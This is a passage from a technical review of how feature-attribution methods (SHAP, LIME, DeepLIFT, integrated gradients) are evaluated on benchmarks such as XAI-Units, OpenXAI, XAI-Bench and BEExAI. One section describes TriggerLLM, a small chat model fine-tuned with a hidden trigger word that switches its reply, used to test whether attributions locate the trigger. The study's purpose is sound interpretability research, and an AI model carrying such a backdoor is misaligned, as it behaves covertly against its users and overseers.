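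## Tests on models whose workings are known

The most convincing of the early tests compared attributions with an answer that the researchers knew in advance. Several later benchmarks, by researchers who had developed none of the three methods, do the same. The main difficulty is that a trained model may rely on features that are only correlated with the ones that determine the labels.

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) designed images in which objects at the centre and at the edge were both relevant to the label. They trained a network that reached 100% accuracy on these images but used only the objects at the edge. An attribution that correctly ignored the central objects would fail a test that scored it against all the objects relevant to the label.

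### Data truth and model truth

Some researchers want attributions to match the data. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) built datasets for one linear and three nonlinear classification problems and chose which features would be important. *EXACT* (2024), which describes a benchmarking platform, argues that importance should be defined from the data because nobody can understand a model of many variables without knowing the distribution of its training data.

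Whether an explanation should be tested against the model or the data depends on who will use it. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) contrasts an applicant who wants to know why a model refused a loan with a biologist who wants to know which genes affect the response to a drug. The applicant needs an explanation of the model, and the biologist needs one of the data. Fidelity concerns the model, so a test based on the data measures fidelity only if the model learned what the test's designers intended.

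One way to know a model's workings is to use a model simple enough to read. Ribeiro and colleagues did this when they checked LIME against the words that small text classifiers used. But simple models may not reveal differences between the methods. On a linear model, SHAP, LIME and DeepLIFT agree once their settings match, so any difference in their scores comes from the settings.

Another approach is to generate data in which no other features can substitute for the ones that determine the label. Agarwal and colleagues generated points with 20 features in ten well-separated clusters. Within each cluster, the features are independent, and a random subset of about a quarter of them determines the label. They prove that the most accurate possible model must rely on those features, but the proof does not cover less accurate models. Their logistic regression was not the most accurate possible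 model, since it classified 81.8% of the test points correctly and their neural network classified 90.3%. It also could not have relied on different features in different clusters, because it has one set of coefficients for all ten.

The remaining option is to set the network's weights by hand. This removes doubt about what the model computes, but a hand-built network may behave differently from a trained one.

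### Hand-built networks in XAI-Units

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, ran all three methods on hand-built networks. Each network does one simple thing, just as a software unit test checks one function, and comes with a matching synthetic dataset. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks with three hidden layers of 100 units on the same data. They scored the attributions for 1,000 test points by mean squared error against the known answer, and repeated everything five times with different random weights. They used the attribution methods in Captum, an open-source library for PyTorch.

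Three of the tests show clear differences between the methods. In the conflict test, ten on/off features can each cancel the effect of a numerical feature, just as a normal temperature is no longer reassuring after a dose of a fever-reducing drug. In the interaction test, an on/off feature changes the weight of a numerical one. In the third test, the network computes a Boolean AND of ten inputs.

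| Method | Conflict, hand-built | Conflict, trained | Interaction, hand-built | Interaction, trained | AND, hand-built | AND, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.089 | 0.000 | 0.045 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.131 | 0.355 | 0.187 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.010 | 0.045 |
| LIME, plain linear fit | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.099 | 0.104 | 0.064 | 0.072 |
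| LIME, lasso | 0.092 | 0.113 | 0.090 | 0.093 | 0.058 | 0.076 |
| Network's own prediction error | 0 | 0.160 | 0 | 0.032 | 0 | 0.001 |

DeepLIFT is perfect on two of the hand-built networks and mediocre on the third. Shapley value sampling beats both versions of LIME in every column of the table. For a plain weighted sum, which is not in the table, every method had zero error on the hand-built networks except LIME with the lasso, which had an error of 0.005 because the lasso penalty shrinks the coefficients. These results match the theory for linear models.

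The columns for trained networks are harder to interpret because the known answer describes what each network was supposed to learn, which may differ from what it learned. In the AND test, for example, AND is true for only one of the 1,024 possible input combinations. If the inputs are spread evenly over these combinations, a network that always answered "false" would have a mean squared error of about 0.004. The trained networks' error was 0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.003, so some of the five could be doing this instead of computing AND. Such a network would also be very easy to explain, which might be why KernelSHAP did better on the trained networks than on the hand-built ones.

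Lee and colleagues encountered a similar problem with images. They trained convolutional networks to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds and measured how much of the attribution fell inside the shape. DeepLIFT's share was 94% when shapes and backgrounds were independent, but 52% when some shapes usually came with certain backgrounds. The lower figure does not indicate lower fidelity, because those networks could improve their predictions by using the background.

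### How the order of removal affects the ranking

The weights of a hand-built network do not by themselves determine the right attribution. When two features interact, someone still has to decide how to divide the credit. Lee and colleagues did this by removing features one at a time, which means setting them to a baseline of zero. For a conflict between a numerical feature $x$ and a cancelling feature $c$, they removed $c$ first:

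$$\phi_c = M(x, c) - M(x, 0), \qquad \phi_x = M(x, 0) - M(0, 0),$$

where $M$ is the network's output. In the interaction test they removed $x$ first:

$$\phi_x = M(x, c) - M(0, c), \qquad \phi_c = M(0, c) - M(0, 0).$$

The "true" scores can depend on the order of removal. Suppose that $x$ adds 1 to the output unless $c$ cancels it, and that both are on, so the output is 0. Removing $c$ first raises the output to 1, and then removing $x$ lowers it to 0, so the scores are 1 for $x$ and −1 for $c$. If $x$ is removed first, neither removal changes the output, and both scores are 0. For the interaction, suppose that $x = 1$ and that its weight is 1 when $c$ is off and 3 when $c$ is on.

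| Scores for $x$ and $c$ | Truth in XAI-Units | Truth with the order reversed | Exact Shapley values | DeepLIFT on the hand-built network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) |
| Interaction | (3, 0) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (3, 0) |

DeepLIFT gives zero to both features in a conflict because they cancel each other and switch off their shared hidden unit. If the benchmark had used the reverse order, DeepLIFT would have been perfect on conflicts and poor on interactions, the opposite of the published result. Exact Shapley values average the two orders, so their error is the same whichever order the benchmark uses, and they can never get a perfect score.

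The size of the errors fits this account. In the example, the Shapley values are half as far from the truth as DeepLIFT's zeros, so their squared error is a quarter as large. A quarter of DeepLIFT's error of 0.175 is 0.044, so most of Shapley value sampling's error of 0.055 would come from how the benchmark defines the truth. DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule, which Shrikumar and colleagues designed for cases like this, would give 0.5 and −0.5 in the example, the same as SHAP.

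The benchmark's definition is still defensible. A doctor who asks how the fever drug changed a risk score wants to compare the score with and without the drug, and the conflict test measures that difference. But there is no neutral reason to remove the cancelling feature first in one test and last in the other, so DeepLIFT's loss on conflicts and its win on interactions are both weak evidence about its fidelity.

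### Two estimates of the same Shapley values

KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling estimate the same quantity, but their errors on conflicts were 0.470 and 0.055, respectively. Lee and colleagues suggest that methods with a linear surrogate, such as LIME and KernelSHAP, perform poorly on strongly nonlinear models. This is plausible for LIME, but it cannot fully explain KernelSHAP's error, because KernelSHAP's regression returns exact Shapley values for any model, however nonlinear, if it covers every combination of features.

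In the AND test, the benchmark divides the change in output equally among the features that would have to change together to flip the output. Exact Shapley values do the same because those features are interchangeable, so any error KernelSHAP makes on the hand-built AND network comes from estimating those values. Its error was 0.355, nearly four times the roughly 0.09 that would result from scoring every feature zero.

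The likely cause is the number of samples. Lee and colleagues do not report how many they used, but the library's defaults would explain the results. Captum's *KernelShap* takes 25 samples by default, although the description of that setting lists 50, and each sample is one query to the model. Captum's *Shapley Value Sampling* also defaults to 25, but these are 25 orderings of the features, and for each ordering the algorithm adds the features in turn and queries the model after adding each one. That takes about 250 queries with ten features and about 500 with the twenty features of the conflict test. KernelSHAP would have had to estimate those twenty features' scores from 25 queries.

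A calculation supports this. With 25 random orders, the expected error of Shapley value sampling on the AND network is about 0.012, and the published error is 0.010. By contrast, the documented default for the SHAP library's sampling explainer is 2,048 queries plus two per feature. For ten features, that is 2,068 queries, more than the 1,024 possible feature combinations.

The KernelSHAP results in XAI-Units therefore reflect a problem with a default setting and don't measure SHAP's fidelity. Shapley value sampling gives a better indication of that here. The same problem may have affected LIME to a lesser degree. Its lasso version, which shrinks noisy coefficients, had about half the error of the plain version on conflicts (0.092 against 0.179).

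### A fault in the DeepLIFT software

DeepLIFT did far worse on another test because of a mistake in the code. The test uses a classifier with a softmax output. Some of its inputs, called common features, add the same amount to every logit. They don't affect the probabilities, so a good explanation of the predicted class should give them a score of zero. The error is the mean squared score of the common features. On the hand-built networks, LIME, KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling all had an error of zero, while DeepLIFT's was 62.9, with a standard deviation of 80.5 over the five trials.

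Shrikumar and colleagues had recommended attributing the logits and then subtracting each feature's mean contribution over all the classes. Captum's version did the subtraction when the user attributed the softmax probabilities, and left it out when the user attributed the logits. Lee and colleagues tried the alternatives:

| What DeepLIFT explained | Error on the common features |
|---|---|
| Softmax output, Captum's default treatment | 62.9 |
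| Logits, without the subtraction | 0.991 |
| Logits, with the subtraction | 0.000 |

Crediting a common feature, as in the middle row, is correct when explaining the logit alone, because the feature does raise the logit. It is wrong only when someone reads the credit as a reason for choosing one class over another. The first row shows a real fault, which moves DeepLIFT from a tie for first place to a distant last.

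The faulty version had an error of only 0.002 on the trained networks, which suggests that the fault can easily go unnoticed in ordinary use. Other comparisons that ran Captum's DeepLIFT on softmax probabilities may have underrated the method.

### A trigger word in a language model

XAI-Units also has a test for language models, but that test leaves out DeepLIFT. Lee and colleagues made TriggerLLM by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, to reply with a single Chinese character whenever a prompt contained the rare word "bumfuzzle" and to behave as usual otherwise. They also made a "deterministic" version, trained harder on the trigger, which solved only 8% of a set of school maths problems, compared with about half for TriggerLLM. The test's score is the attribution on the trigger word divided by all the positive attribution in the prompt, so 1 is ideal.

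| Method | Prompts | TriggerLLM | Deterministic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature removal | 1,000 | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 100 | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | 1,000 | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The methods rank in the same order on both models. Single-feature removal scores highest, as expected, because one word controls the reply and the method only has to remove it. If the reply depended on nothing else, exact Shapley values would also score 1, because they assign zero to words that never affect the output. Shapley value sampling scored 0.669, possibly because of sampling error or because other words affect the reply once most of the prompt is removed. KernelSHAP again did much worse than Shapley value sampling, and a prompt has many more features than the ten or twenty in the tabular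 tests.

The low scores for TriggerLLM are more troubling, since it too produced the trigger reply every time. Every method put less than a tenth of the positive attribution on the one word that the designers knew to be decisive. Either all five methods failed, or fine-tuning left the reply dependent on the rest of the prompt in ways the designers had not intended. The test cannot show which explanation is right, because nobody set this model's weights by hand.

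### Slopes as the right answer in OpenXAI

For the OpenXAI benchmark, Agarwal and colleagues trained a logistic regression on each of eight tabular datasets and compared the attributions for up to 1,000 test points per dataset with the model's coefficients. They measured feature agreement, which is the share of top features that the rankings by attribution and by coefficient have in common, averaged over every possible list length. Their published results appear to show LIME scoring far higher than SHAP. The benchmark does not include DeepLIFT.

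| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | Gradient times input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity loans (HELOC) | 0.910 | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.149 |
| Adult Income | 0.924 | 0.363 | 0.359 | 0.188 |
| COMPAS (bail decisions) | 0.999 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.209 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.954 | 0.140 | 0.124 | 0.197 |

Plain gradients scored 1.000 or just below it on all of these datasets. SHAP did worse than random scores on the last one.

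SHAP scores poorly because the benchmark compares its contributions with the model's coefficients, which are slopes. For example, a logistic regression might have a coefficient of 3 for income and 1 for debt, and an applicant might have scaled values of 0.1 and 0.9. With a baseline of zero, income contributes 0.3 to the logit and debt 0.9. SHAP correctly ranks debt first for this applicant, but this counts as an error because income has the larger coefficient. LIME avoids this problem because Agarwal and colleagues ran it without its usual bins, on copies of the input with a little Gaussian noise added, so it estimated slopes.

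The third column of the table confirms this. On the logit of a logistic regression, gradient times input equals the contribution from a baseline of zero. SHAP's agreement with the coefficients is almost the same as that of gradient times input on every dataset, so SHAP was evidently estimating contributions fairly well. Integrated gradients scored 1.000 because the benchmark left out its final multiplication by the input. With that step, it would also have returned contributions.

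OpenXAI also reports the noise-based prediction gap on important features, which doesn't require a known correct explanation. A larger gap is better. On neural networks with two hidden layers, LIME beat SHAP on seven of the eight datasets. On Adult Income, the gap was 0.230 for LIME, 0.068 for SHAP and 0.069 for random scores. On the home equity data, the gaps were 0.081, 0.044 and 0.042, respectively.

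This test also favours methods that estimate slopes. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, the same as the noise LIME used to fit its surrogate, whereas SHAP measures the effect of moving a feature to zero. Han and colleagues found the same pattern in their life expectancy experiment.

German Credit, the exception, also fits this explanation. SHAP scored 0.063 on it and LIME 0.056. Many of its features are categories, which the test flips rather than changing slightly, and a flip is closer to the change that SHAP describes. OpenXAI is good evidence that LIME, set up in this way, finds the features to which a prediction is locally most sensitive, but it has little bearing on which method gives better contributions.

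### SHAP and LIME on correlated data

Liu and colleagues lean toward the opposite view. Their benchmark, XAI-Bench, also omits DeepLIFT. It generates features from a known distribution, such as a multivariate Gaussian in which every pair of features has the same correlation $\rho$, and trains a model on them. Because they know the distribution, they can compute exactly the conditional averages that researchers can only approximate on real data.

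They explained a neural network that predicts a number, trained on data with $\rho = 0.5$, and repeated each experiment ten times:

| Measure | SHAP | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with single-feature effects (higher is better) | 0.651 | 0.524 | 0.002 |
| Correlation with conditional Shapley values (higher is better) | 0.810 | 0.711 | 0.004 |
| ROAR, as an area (higher is better) | 0.455 | 0.432 | 0.380 |
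| Infidelity (lower is better) | 0.050 | 0.053 | 0.114 |

SHAP does better on every row, but only the first two gaps are larger than the variation between repeats. The second row favours SHAP by design, because it uses Shapley values as the correct answer. A variant of SHAP that allows for correlated features did even better on that row, at 0.930. On decision trees trained on simulated wine and forest-fire data, SHAP again led clearly on the first two measures, and the two methods were close on infidelity.

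Agarwal and colleagues object that a model trained on this data may not follow the data's structure. This objection is weaker here than it might seem, because Liu and colleagues calculated their measures from the trained model's own outputs. The data affects these measures through the conditional averages, which can give credit to features the model never uses.

This affects how to read their finding that attributions become less faithful as correlation rises. On linear data, most methods correlated with the single-feature effects at above 0.9 when the features were independent. LIME's score fell by as much as 90% when $\rho$ reached 0.99. For a linear model, the effect of losing feature $i$ under this measure is

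$$\big|\beta_i\,(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i \mid \text{the other features}])\big| .$$

At a correlation of 0.99, the other features almost determine $x_i$, so the difference in the brackets is close to zero and depends little on the size of $x_i$. An attribution that describes the model's arithmetic perfectly could therefore still score badly. Liu and colleagues offer a second version of each measure that treats features as independent, and recommend it for questions about the model, such as why it refused a loan.

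### DeepSHAP and LIME on a network that counts colours

Zhang and colleagues hand-built a larger network, with 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, modelled on an ordinary image classifier. Each input image shows patches of several colours on a plain background, and the network identifies the colour that covers the most pixels. One part of the network detects each colour and another counts the pixels. Every pixel in a patch matters equally. Pixels of the winning colour raise the prediction's score, and pixels of the other colours lower it because of the softmax.

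They compared attributions with this answer using an F1 score, which combines the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels with the share of relevant pixels found, and set 0.5 as the pass mark. DeepSHAP passed when they ignored signs. It failed when they scored positive and negative pixels separately, because it gave a mixture of positive and negative scores to pixels of the same colour in the same patch. Its heatmaps for VGG16, a trained image network, showed similar mixtures on neighbouring pixels, although the correct signs for that network are unknown. DeepSHAP was therefore more reliable at identifying relevant pixels than at showing whether they counted for or against the classification.

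Changing only how the software divided the image into superpixels changed LIME's result. LIME failed with the Felzenszwalb algorithm. With Quickshift it passed at the 0.5 level but would have failed at 0.6, and with SAM, a neural network trained to outline objects, it passed at both. LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same score, so if a superpixel covers parts of both a patch and the background, the score must be wrong for one of them.

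The choice of baseline mattered just as much. The background colour, which the network ignores, was a grey that is hard to tell from black by eye, with red, green and blue values of 20. Integrated gradients passed with that grey as its baseline and failed with pure black, the usual default.

Because Zhang and colleagues knew the true answer, they could also check the removal tests that researchers use when they don't. They ranked the attribution methods by each removal test and by the true answer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They then rewired the network to respond unpredictably to colours it was not designed to handle, as trained networks may do with unfamiliar inputs, and repeated the comparison.

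| Removal test | Correlation with the true ranking | After rewiring |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Sensitivity-N, which is closely related to faithfulness correlation, performed best. On the rewired network, the insertion test produced a ranking of the methods essentially unrelated to the true one.

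## Removing features from trained tabular models

Researchers rarely know the right attribution for an ordinary trained model, so they usually rely on removal tests. Two studies from 2024 ran SHAP, LIME and DeepLIFT on the same networks trained on tabular data. Shapley value sampling did best overall in the larger study, but the ranking in both studies depended on the measure. Other studies compare only LIME and SHAP, often on tree ensembles.

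### BEExAI and the Diamonds network

For the BEExAI benchmark, Sithakoul and colleagues trained a neural network with three layers of 128 units and an XGBoost tree ensemble on each of about 50 public datasets, which had between 3 and 359 features. They explained 1,000 test points per dataset and repeated the whole process, including training, with five random seeds. They computed the attributions with Captum, which implements only the Rescale rule for DeepLIFT. The removal tests set features to zero, which is also Captum's default baseline for these methods, so the tests and the attributions probably measured the same kind of change.

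The paper gives full results for one dataset, Diamonds, where the models predict a diamond's price from nine features. This is a regression task, so the results say nothing directly about classifiers. For the classifiers, the paper reports only how often each method came first and leaves the detailed tables to the project's code repository. The Diamonds network was accurate, with an R² of 0.979, and produced these scores:

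| Measure | Shapley sampling | KernelSHAP | LIME | DeepLIFT | Integrated gradients | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation (high is better) | **0.884** | 0.773 | 0.728 | 0.784 | 0.838 | 0.302 |
| Comprehensiveness (high) | **0.110** | 0.103 | 0.101 | 0.086 | 0.105 | 0.077 |
| Sufficiency (low) | **0.068** | 0.074 | 0.078 | 0.098 | **0.068** | 0.110 |
| Area under the performance curve (low) | 0.204 | 0.223 | 0.232 | 0.243 | **0.200** | 0.238 |
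| Monotonicity (high) | 0.825 | 0.775 | 0.700 | **0.975** | 0.825 | 0.875 |
| Infidelity (low) | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.107 | 0.100 | **0.098** |

The performance curve is a deletion test that tracks the model's performance instead of its output. Monotonicity measures whether features with higher scores also have larger effects when the evaluator adds them one at a time.

Shapley value sampling beats LIME on every measure except infidelity, where they are level. DeepLIFT comes third on faithfulness correlation, first on monotonicity and last on infidelity. Integrated gradients does nearly as well as Shapley value sampling on most rows and needs far less computation on large tables. BEExAI's software also includes single-feature removal, but the published results leave it out, so they don't show whether any of these methods improves on it.

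### What each measure rewards

Faithfulness correlation depends on all the scores, including the small ones. BEExAI removes a fifth of the features at a time, which on Diamonds means one or two, and tries 20 random sets for each test point. The metric puts LIME at a disadvantage because LIME's sparse surrogate gives many features a score at or near zero. LIME's attributions had a sparseness of 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.44 to 0.48 for the other methods. If two features have small but different effects and both score zero, the scores don't show which removal will have the larger effect.

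Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the top 30% of features, or about three on Diamonds. Zeros further down the list therefore don't lower LIME's results, and it nearly catches up with KernelSHAP and overtakes DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT's scores correlate fairly well with the effects of small removals, but it seems to choose its top three features less well than LIME does. The Rescale rule might be responsible, since it can give all the credit to one of two necessary features, as on the minimum network, which leaves the other out of the top three.

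For regression tasks, Sithakoul and colleagues also ignored the signs of the attributions and, for most of the measures, the direction of the output change. They had found that signed rankings gave odd sufficiency curves on Diamonds. The output changed when they removed the features with large positive scores, then hardly changed, then changed again when they reached the features with large negative scores. Ranking by absolute value fixes this but makes faithfulness correlation less exact. If one feature adds 0.3 to a prediction and another subtracts 0.3, removing both leaves the prediction unchanged, but their absolute scores add up to 0.6.

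DeepLIFT's higher monotonicity score is weak evidence, because nine features allow only eight comparisons between consecutive steps. The published averages and standard deviations fit a single score per seed, in eighths, which suggests that the benchmark averaged the effects over all 1,000 diamonds before comparing them. For example, four perfect scores and one score of 7/8 would give DeepLIFT's 0.975 ± 0.05. On that reading, DeepLIFT got 39 of 40 comparisons right across the five seeds, Shapley sampling 33 and LIME 28. An average curve can have the right shape even when the ranking is wrong for many individual diamonds. The plain gradient got 35 right, more than Shapley sampling, although its faithfulness correlation was only 0.302.

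In this benchmark, Sithakoul and colleagues also measure infidelity, which is a different property. They add random Gaussian noise to the inputs and multiply the noise by the attributions to predict the change in output. As explained earlier, this works when the attributions are slopes but not when they are contributions.

If the noise is independent for each feature and has variance $\sigma^2$, expanding the square in the definition of infidelity gives

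$$\text{infidelity} = c + \sigma^2 \sum_i (\phi_i - s_i)^2 ,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$ and $s_i$ is the model's slope for that feature, averaged over the noisy inputs. The constant $c$ depends on the model and the noise but not on the attribution. The measure therefore ranks attributions by how close they are to a smoothed gradient. A perfect set of Shapley values can lose to a set of zeros, if the zeros happen to be closer to the slopes.

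This helps explain why the plain gradient had the lowest infidelity on Diamonds and on 45% of the networks overall, more than any other method. The constant is the same for every method, which is probably why such different attributions all scored between 0.098 and 0.107. The noise was also very large, with a standard deviation equal to the average distance between data points. For nine features on a common scale, that distance is about $\sqrt{2 \times 9} \approx 4.2$ times the standard deviation of a single feature. Even the smoothed gradient therefore mostly describes how the network behaves on inputs unlike any real diamond.

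### First places across fifty datasets

Shapley sampling's lead on Diamonds is typical of the benchmark. For networks, it came first on more than 59% of the datasets on each of the first four measures in the table, and no other method came first on more than 12%. Monotonicity was almost evenly split, with Shapley sampling first on 33% of the datasets, DeepLIFT on 32% and LIME on 28%.

These percentages count only first places, not the size of the lead, so a method that came a close second on every dataset would score zero. On Diamonds, for example, integrated gradients was within 0.005 of Shapley sampling on comprehensiveness, level with it on sufficiency and slightly ahead on the performance curve.

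Shapley sampling and KernelSHAP estimate the same quantity, so they would share the first places if both estimates were accurate. The gap between them is probably again due to the number of queries. With Captum's defaults, Shapley sampling would query the Diamonds network about 225 times for each diamond, and KernelSHAP 25 times. With 359 features, Shapley sampling would use almost 9,000 queries and KernelSHAP still only 25. LIME also draws a fixed number of samples by default, so its losses to Shapley sampling may come partly from using fewer queries. A fair rerun would give all three methods the same number. On Diamonds, 512 queries would be enough to compute the Shapley values exactly.

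A larger sampling budget cannot explain the lead of Shapley values over DeepLIFT, because DeepLIFT does not sample. On the regression tasks, that lead is the best evidence in the benchmark that Shapley values predict the effects of removing features better than DeepLIFT's Rescale scores. The results on the classification tasks are less clear because those networks end in a softmax, and the fault that Lee and colleagues found in Captum's DeepLIFT affects softmax outputs. If Sithakoul and colleagues used a version with the fault, DeepLIFT's rank on classifiers is too low by an unknown amount.

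DeepLIFT has no results for XGBoost, so the comparison there covers only Shapley sampling, KernelSHAP and LIME. Shapley sampling again came first most often on the same four measures, and more than 70% of the time on monotonicity. On infidelity it tied with LIME, at 38% each. Some margins were again small. On Diamonds, Shapley sampling scored 0.911 to LIME's 0.837 on faithfulness correlation, but only 0.199 to 0.197 on comprehensiveness, a gap well within the variation between seeds.

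### High determination and high infidelity

DeepLIFT came out first on one measure and last on another in a smaller study. Fluri (2024), in *Feature Importance for Deep Neural Networks*, compared five methods on neural networks trained on data of varying complexity. Determination is the study's measure of predictive power, for which higher values are better. The table gives the averages over 100 repeated experiments on each of two sets of data:

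| Method | Determination, case I | Determination, case II | Infidelity, case I | Infidelity, case II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | **0.236** | **0.174** | 0.0040 | 0.0041 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.223 | 0.146 | 0.0028 | 0.0029 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.186 | 0.129 | 0.0035 | 0.0033 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.183 | 0.126 | 0.0037 | 0.0036 |
| LIME | 0.107 | 0.101 | **0.0025** | **0.0026** |

Some of these gaps may be noise. The determination scores varied a lot between repeats, with standard deviations of 0.114 for DeepLIFT and 0.144 for Shapley sampling in case I. If the repeats are treated as independent, DeepLIFT's lead of 0.013 over Shapley sampling is smaller than its standard error of about 0.018, while LIME's deficit of 0.129 is almost nine standard errors. On infidelity, DeepLIFT is clearly worse than LIME, but LIME's lead over Shapley sampling is less than two standard errors.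 Shapley sampling is therefore the only one of the five methods that is close to the best on both measures.

Of the two measures, infidelity is closer to fidelity because it tests the scores against changes in the network's output. LIME may have done well on it for the same reason the plain gradient did in BEExAI. If the test multiplies the scores by random noise, it favours slopes, as well as small scores over large ones that point in the wrong direction. A test that switched features to their baseline could rank the methods differently.

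Fluri found that the ranking also changed with the data. DeepLIFT had the highest determination in most cases, but Shapley sampling scored higher in the more complex ones. DeepLIFT had the lower infidelity in an application to real data, although it ranked last on infidelity in the table. Determination fell considerably for all the methods as the features became more correlated, but adding irrelevant features made little difference.

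### LIME and SHAP on income and credit data

The lead passes from LIME to SHAP within a single table of *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*. The survey's authors explained 50 test records from each of two datasets. Adult is about whether a person earns more than \$50,000 a year, and German Credit is about whether a borrower is a good risk. Their models were logistic regression and two kinds of tree ensemble, XGBoost and CatBoost. Five of the six comparisons look like this:

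| Data and model | Surrogate fit, LIME | Surrogate fit, SHAP | Faithfulness correlation, LIME | Faithfulness correlation, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, XGBoost | **0.977** | 0.877 | 0.03 | **0.36** |
| Adult, CatBoost | **0.960** | 0.777 | 0.08 | **0.44** |
| German Credit, logistic regression | **0.984** | 0.910 | **0.23** | 0.19 |
| German Credit, XGBoost | **0.999** | 0.821 | 0.16 | **0.44** |
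| German Credit, CatBoost | **0.979** | 0.670 | 0.34 | **0.43** |

Surrogate fit, which the survey calls fidelity, is the share of the model's decisions that the explanation reproduces. LIME's figures come from the same altered copies of the input used to fit its surrogate, which makes the test easy. The test is even easier if most of the copies get the same decision. If the model approves 95% of them, a surrogate that always predicts "approve" scores 0.95 without using any feature.

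SHAP has no surrogate, so the survey instead scored a classifier trained on the sum of each record's SHAP values. This is an odd test because, by completeness, that sum already determines the model's decision. If the model's average output is 0.3 and it approves anyone above 0.5, it approves exactly the people whose SHAP values sum to more than 0.2. A single cut-off on the sum would reproduce every decision and give SHAP a perfect score. Scores as low as 0.67 must come from the extra classifier or how it was trained. They are not evidence that SHAP misdescribes the model, although the survey suggests that SHAP may be a poor way to explain CatBoost.

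Faithfulness correlation is the more informative half of the table. The survey's version removes features one after another and correlates their attribution scores with the effect on the model. SHAP leads clearly in three of the five comparisons, both with XGBoost and one with CatBoost on Adult. In the other two, the gaps are small for a sample of 50 records. The correlations also vary widely from person to person. For XGBoost on Adult, SHAP's average is 0.36 with a standard deviation of 0.49, so the correlation was probably negative for many people.

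The survey also assessed monotonicity but reported no scores because no model was monotonic. It assessed individual records, whereas BEExAI seems to have assessed an average curve, which would explain BEExAI's high values for nominally the same measure.

### Opposite winners on additive models

Of two further comparisons of LIME and SHAP on real tabular data, one strongly favored LIME and the other strongly favored SHAP. Neither removes features, but together they help explain why removal tests disagree.

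SHAP does much better than the other methods in the first comparison. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) trained models that are sums of separate functions, each of which uses one feature or a small group, so they could read the true contributions directly from the model. They scored each attribution by its cosine distance from those contributions, which is 0 if the two point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

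| Data | Additive curves, LIME | Additive curves, SHAP | Additive networks, LIME | Additive networks, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (house prices) | 0.709 | 0.001 | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.781 | 0.000 | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| FICO (credit) | 0.949 | 0.003 | 0.193 | 0.001 |

SHAP's near-perfect scores are roughly what the theory predicts for sums of one-feature functions, but the conversion to a common scale also helped. SHAP values measure contributions relative to the average, so Carmichael and Scheirer added the true average contribution back to each one. Even if every SHAP value were zero, the added average would be a fairly accurate estimate for any feature whose contribution varies little from person to person.

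LIME had no such advantage. Carmichael and Scheirer calculated its contributions by multiplying its slopes by the feature values, which works for a straight line through zero but not for most curves. If a feature contributes $x^2$, its contribution at $x = 3$ is 9, but multiplying the slope of 6 by 3 gives 18. LIME with on/off switches for the features would not have this problem. The size of the gap therefore depends on this conversion as well as on the methods.

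They also tested 2,000 randomly generated formulas, many with interactions. SHAP again had the smallest errors, but every method's errors grew with the number of features and the complexity of the interactions. For interacting features, the test compares only the group's total credit. SHAP's (1, 1) and DeepLIFT's (0, 2) on the minimum network would therefore score the same, so the test cannot show which method divides the credit better.

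They ranked the explanation methods separately by how closely the contributions added up to the model's output and by how close the contributions were to the true ones. The two rankings were identical for the additive networks on COMPAS, but their correlation was only 0.2 for the additive curves on FICO. These figures are rough because each ranking included so few methods, but they show that an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs well and still credit the wrong features.

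Potyka and colleagues found the opposite on medical and banknote data. They compared attributions with the weights of logistic regressions, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when both put the features in the same order. On three datasets, LIME scored between 0.976 and 1.000, while SHAP scored 0.166, −0.073 and 0.272. For networks with five small hidden layers, they compared attributions with the gradient instead. LIME scored between 0.837 and 0.938, and SHAP stayed below 0.3. Changing SHAP's settings did not help, and they concluded that SHAP does not capture the classifier's behaviour.

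Other settings would probably not have helped, because the scores were again compared with a slope, as in OpenXAI. For the first banknote in the test set, two features had weights of −10.2 and −7.5. LIME gave them similar scores, −0.270 and −0.212, while SHAP gave them −0.443 and −0.014. SHAP's near-zero score for the second feature is correct, despite the large weight, if this banknote is about average on that feature. Resetting the feature to its average would then barely change the output, so SHAP would do better on a removal test. LIME would do better on a test that adds noise, because a small change to the second feature would move the output almost as much as a small change to the first.

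## Comparisons on images, text and language models

The tabular datasets in the previous tests had at most a few hundred features. A standard ImageNet photograph has 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, and a film review can have more than 800 words. LIME and KernelSHAP would need a huge number of queries to score each pixel separately, so they usually score groups of pixels. Many studies of text and language models leave out at least one of the three methods.

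### How grouping pixels affects a test

DeepLIFT scores single pixels, whereas LIME and KernelSHAP give every pixel in a superpixel the same score. Lundberg and Lee avoided this mismatch in 2017 by having LIME perturb single pixels, but their digit images had only 784 pixels each.

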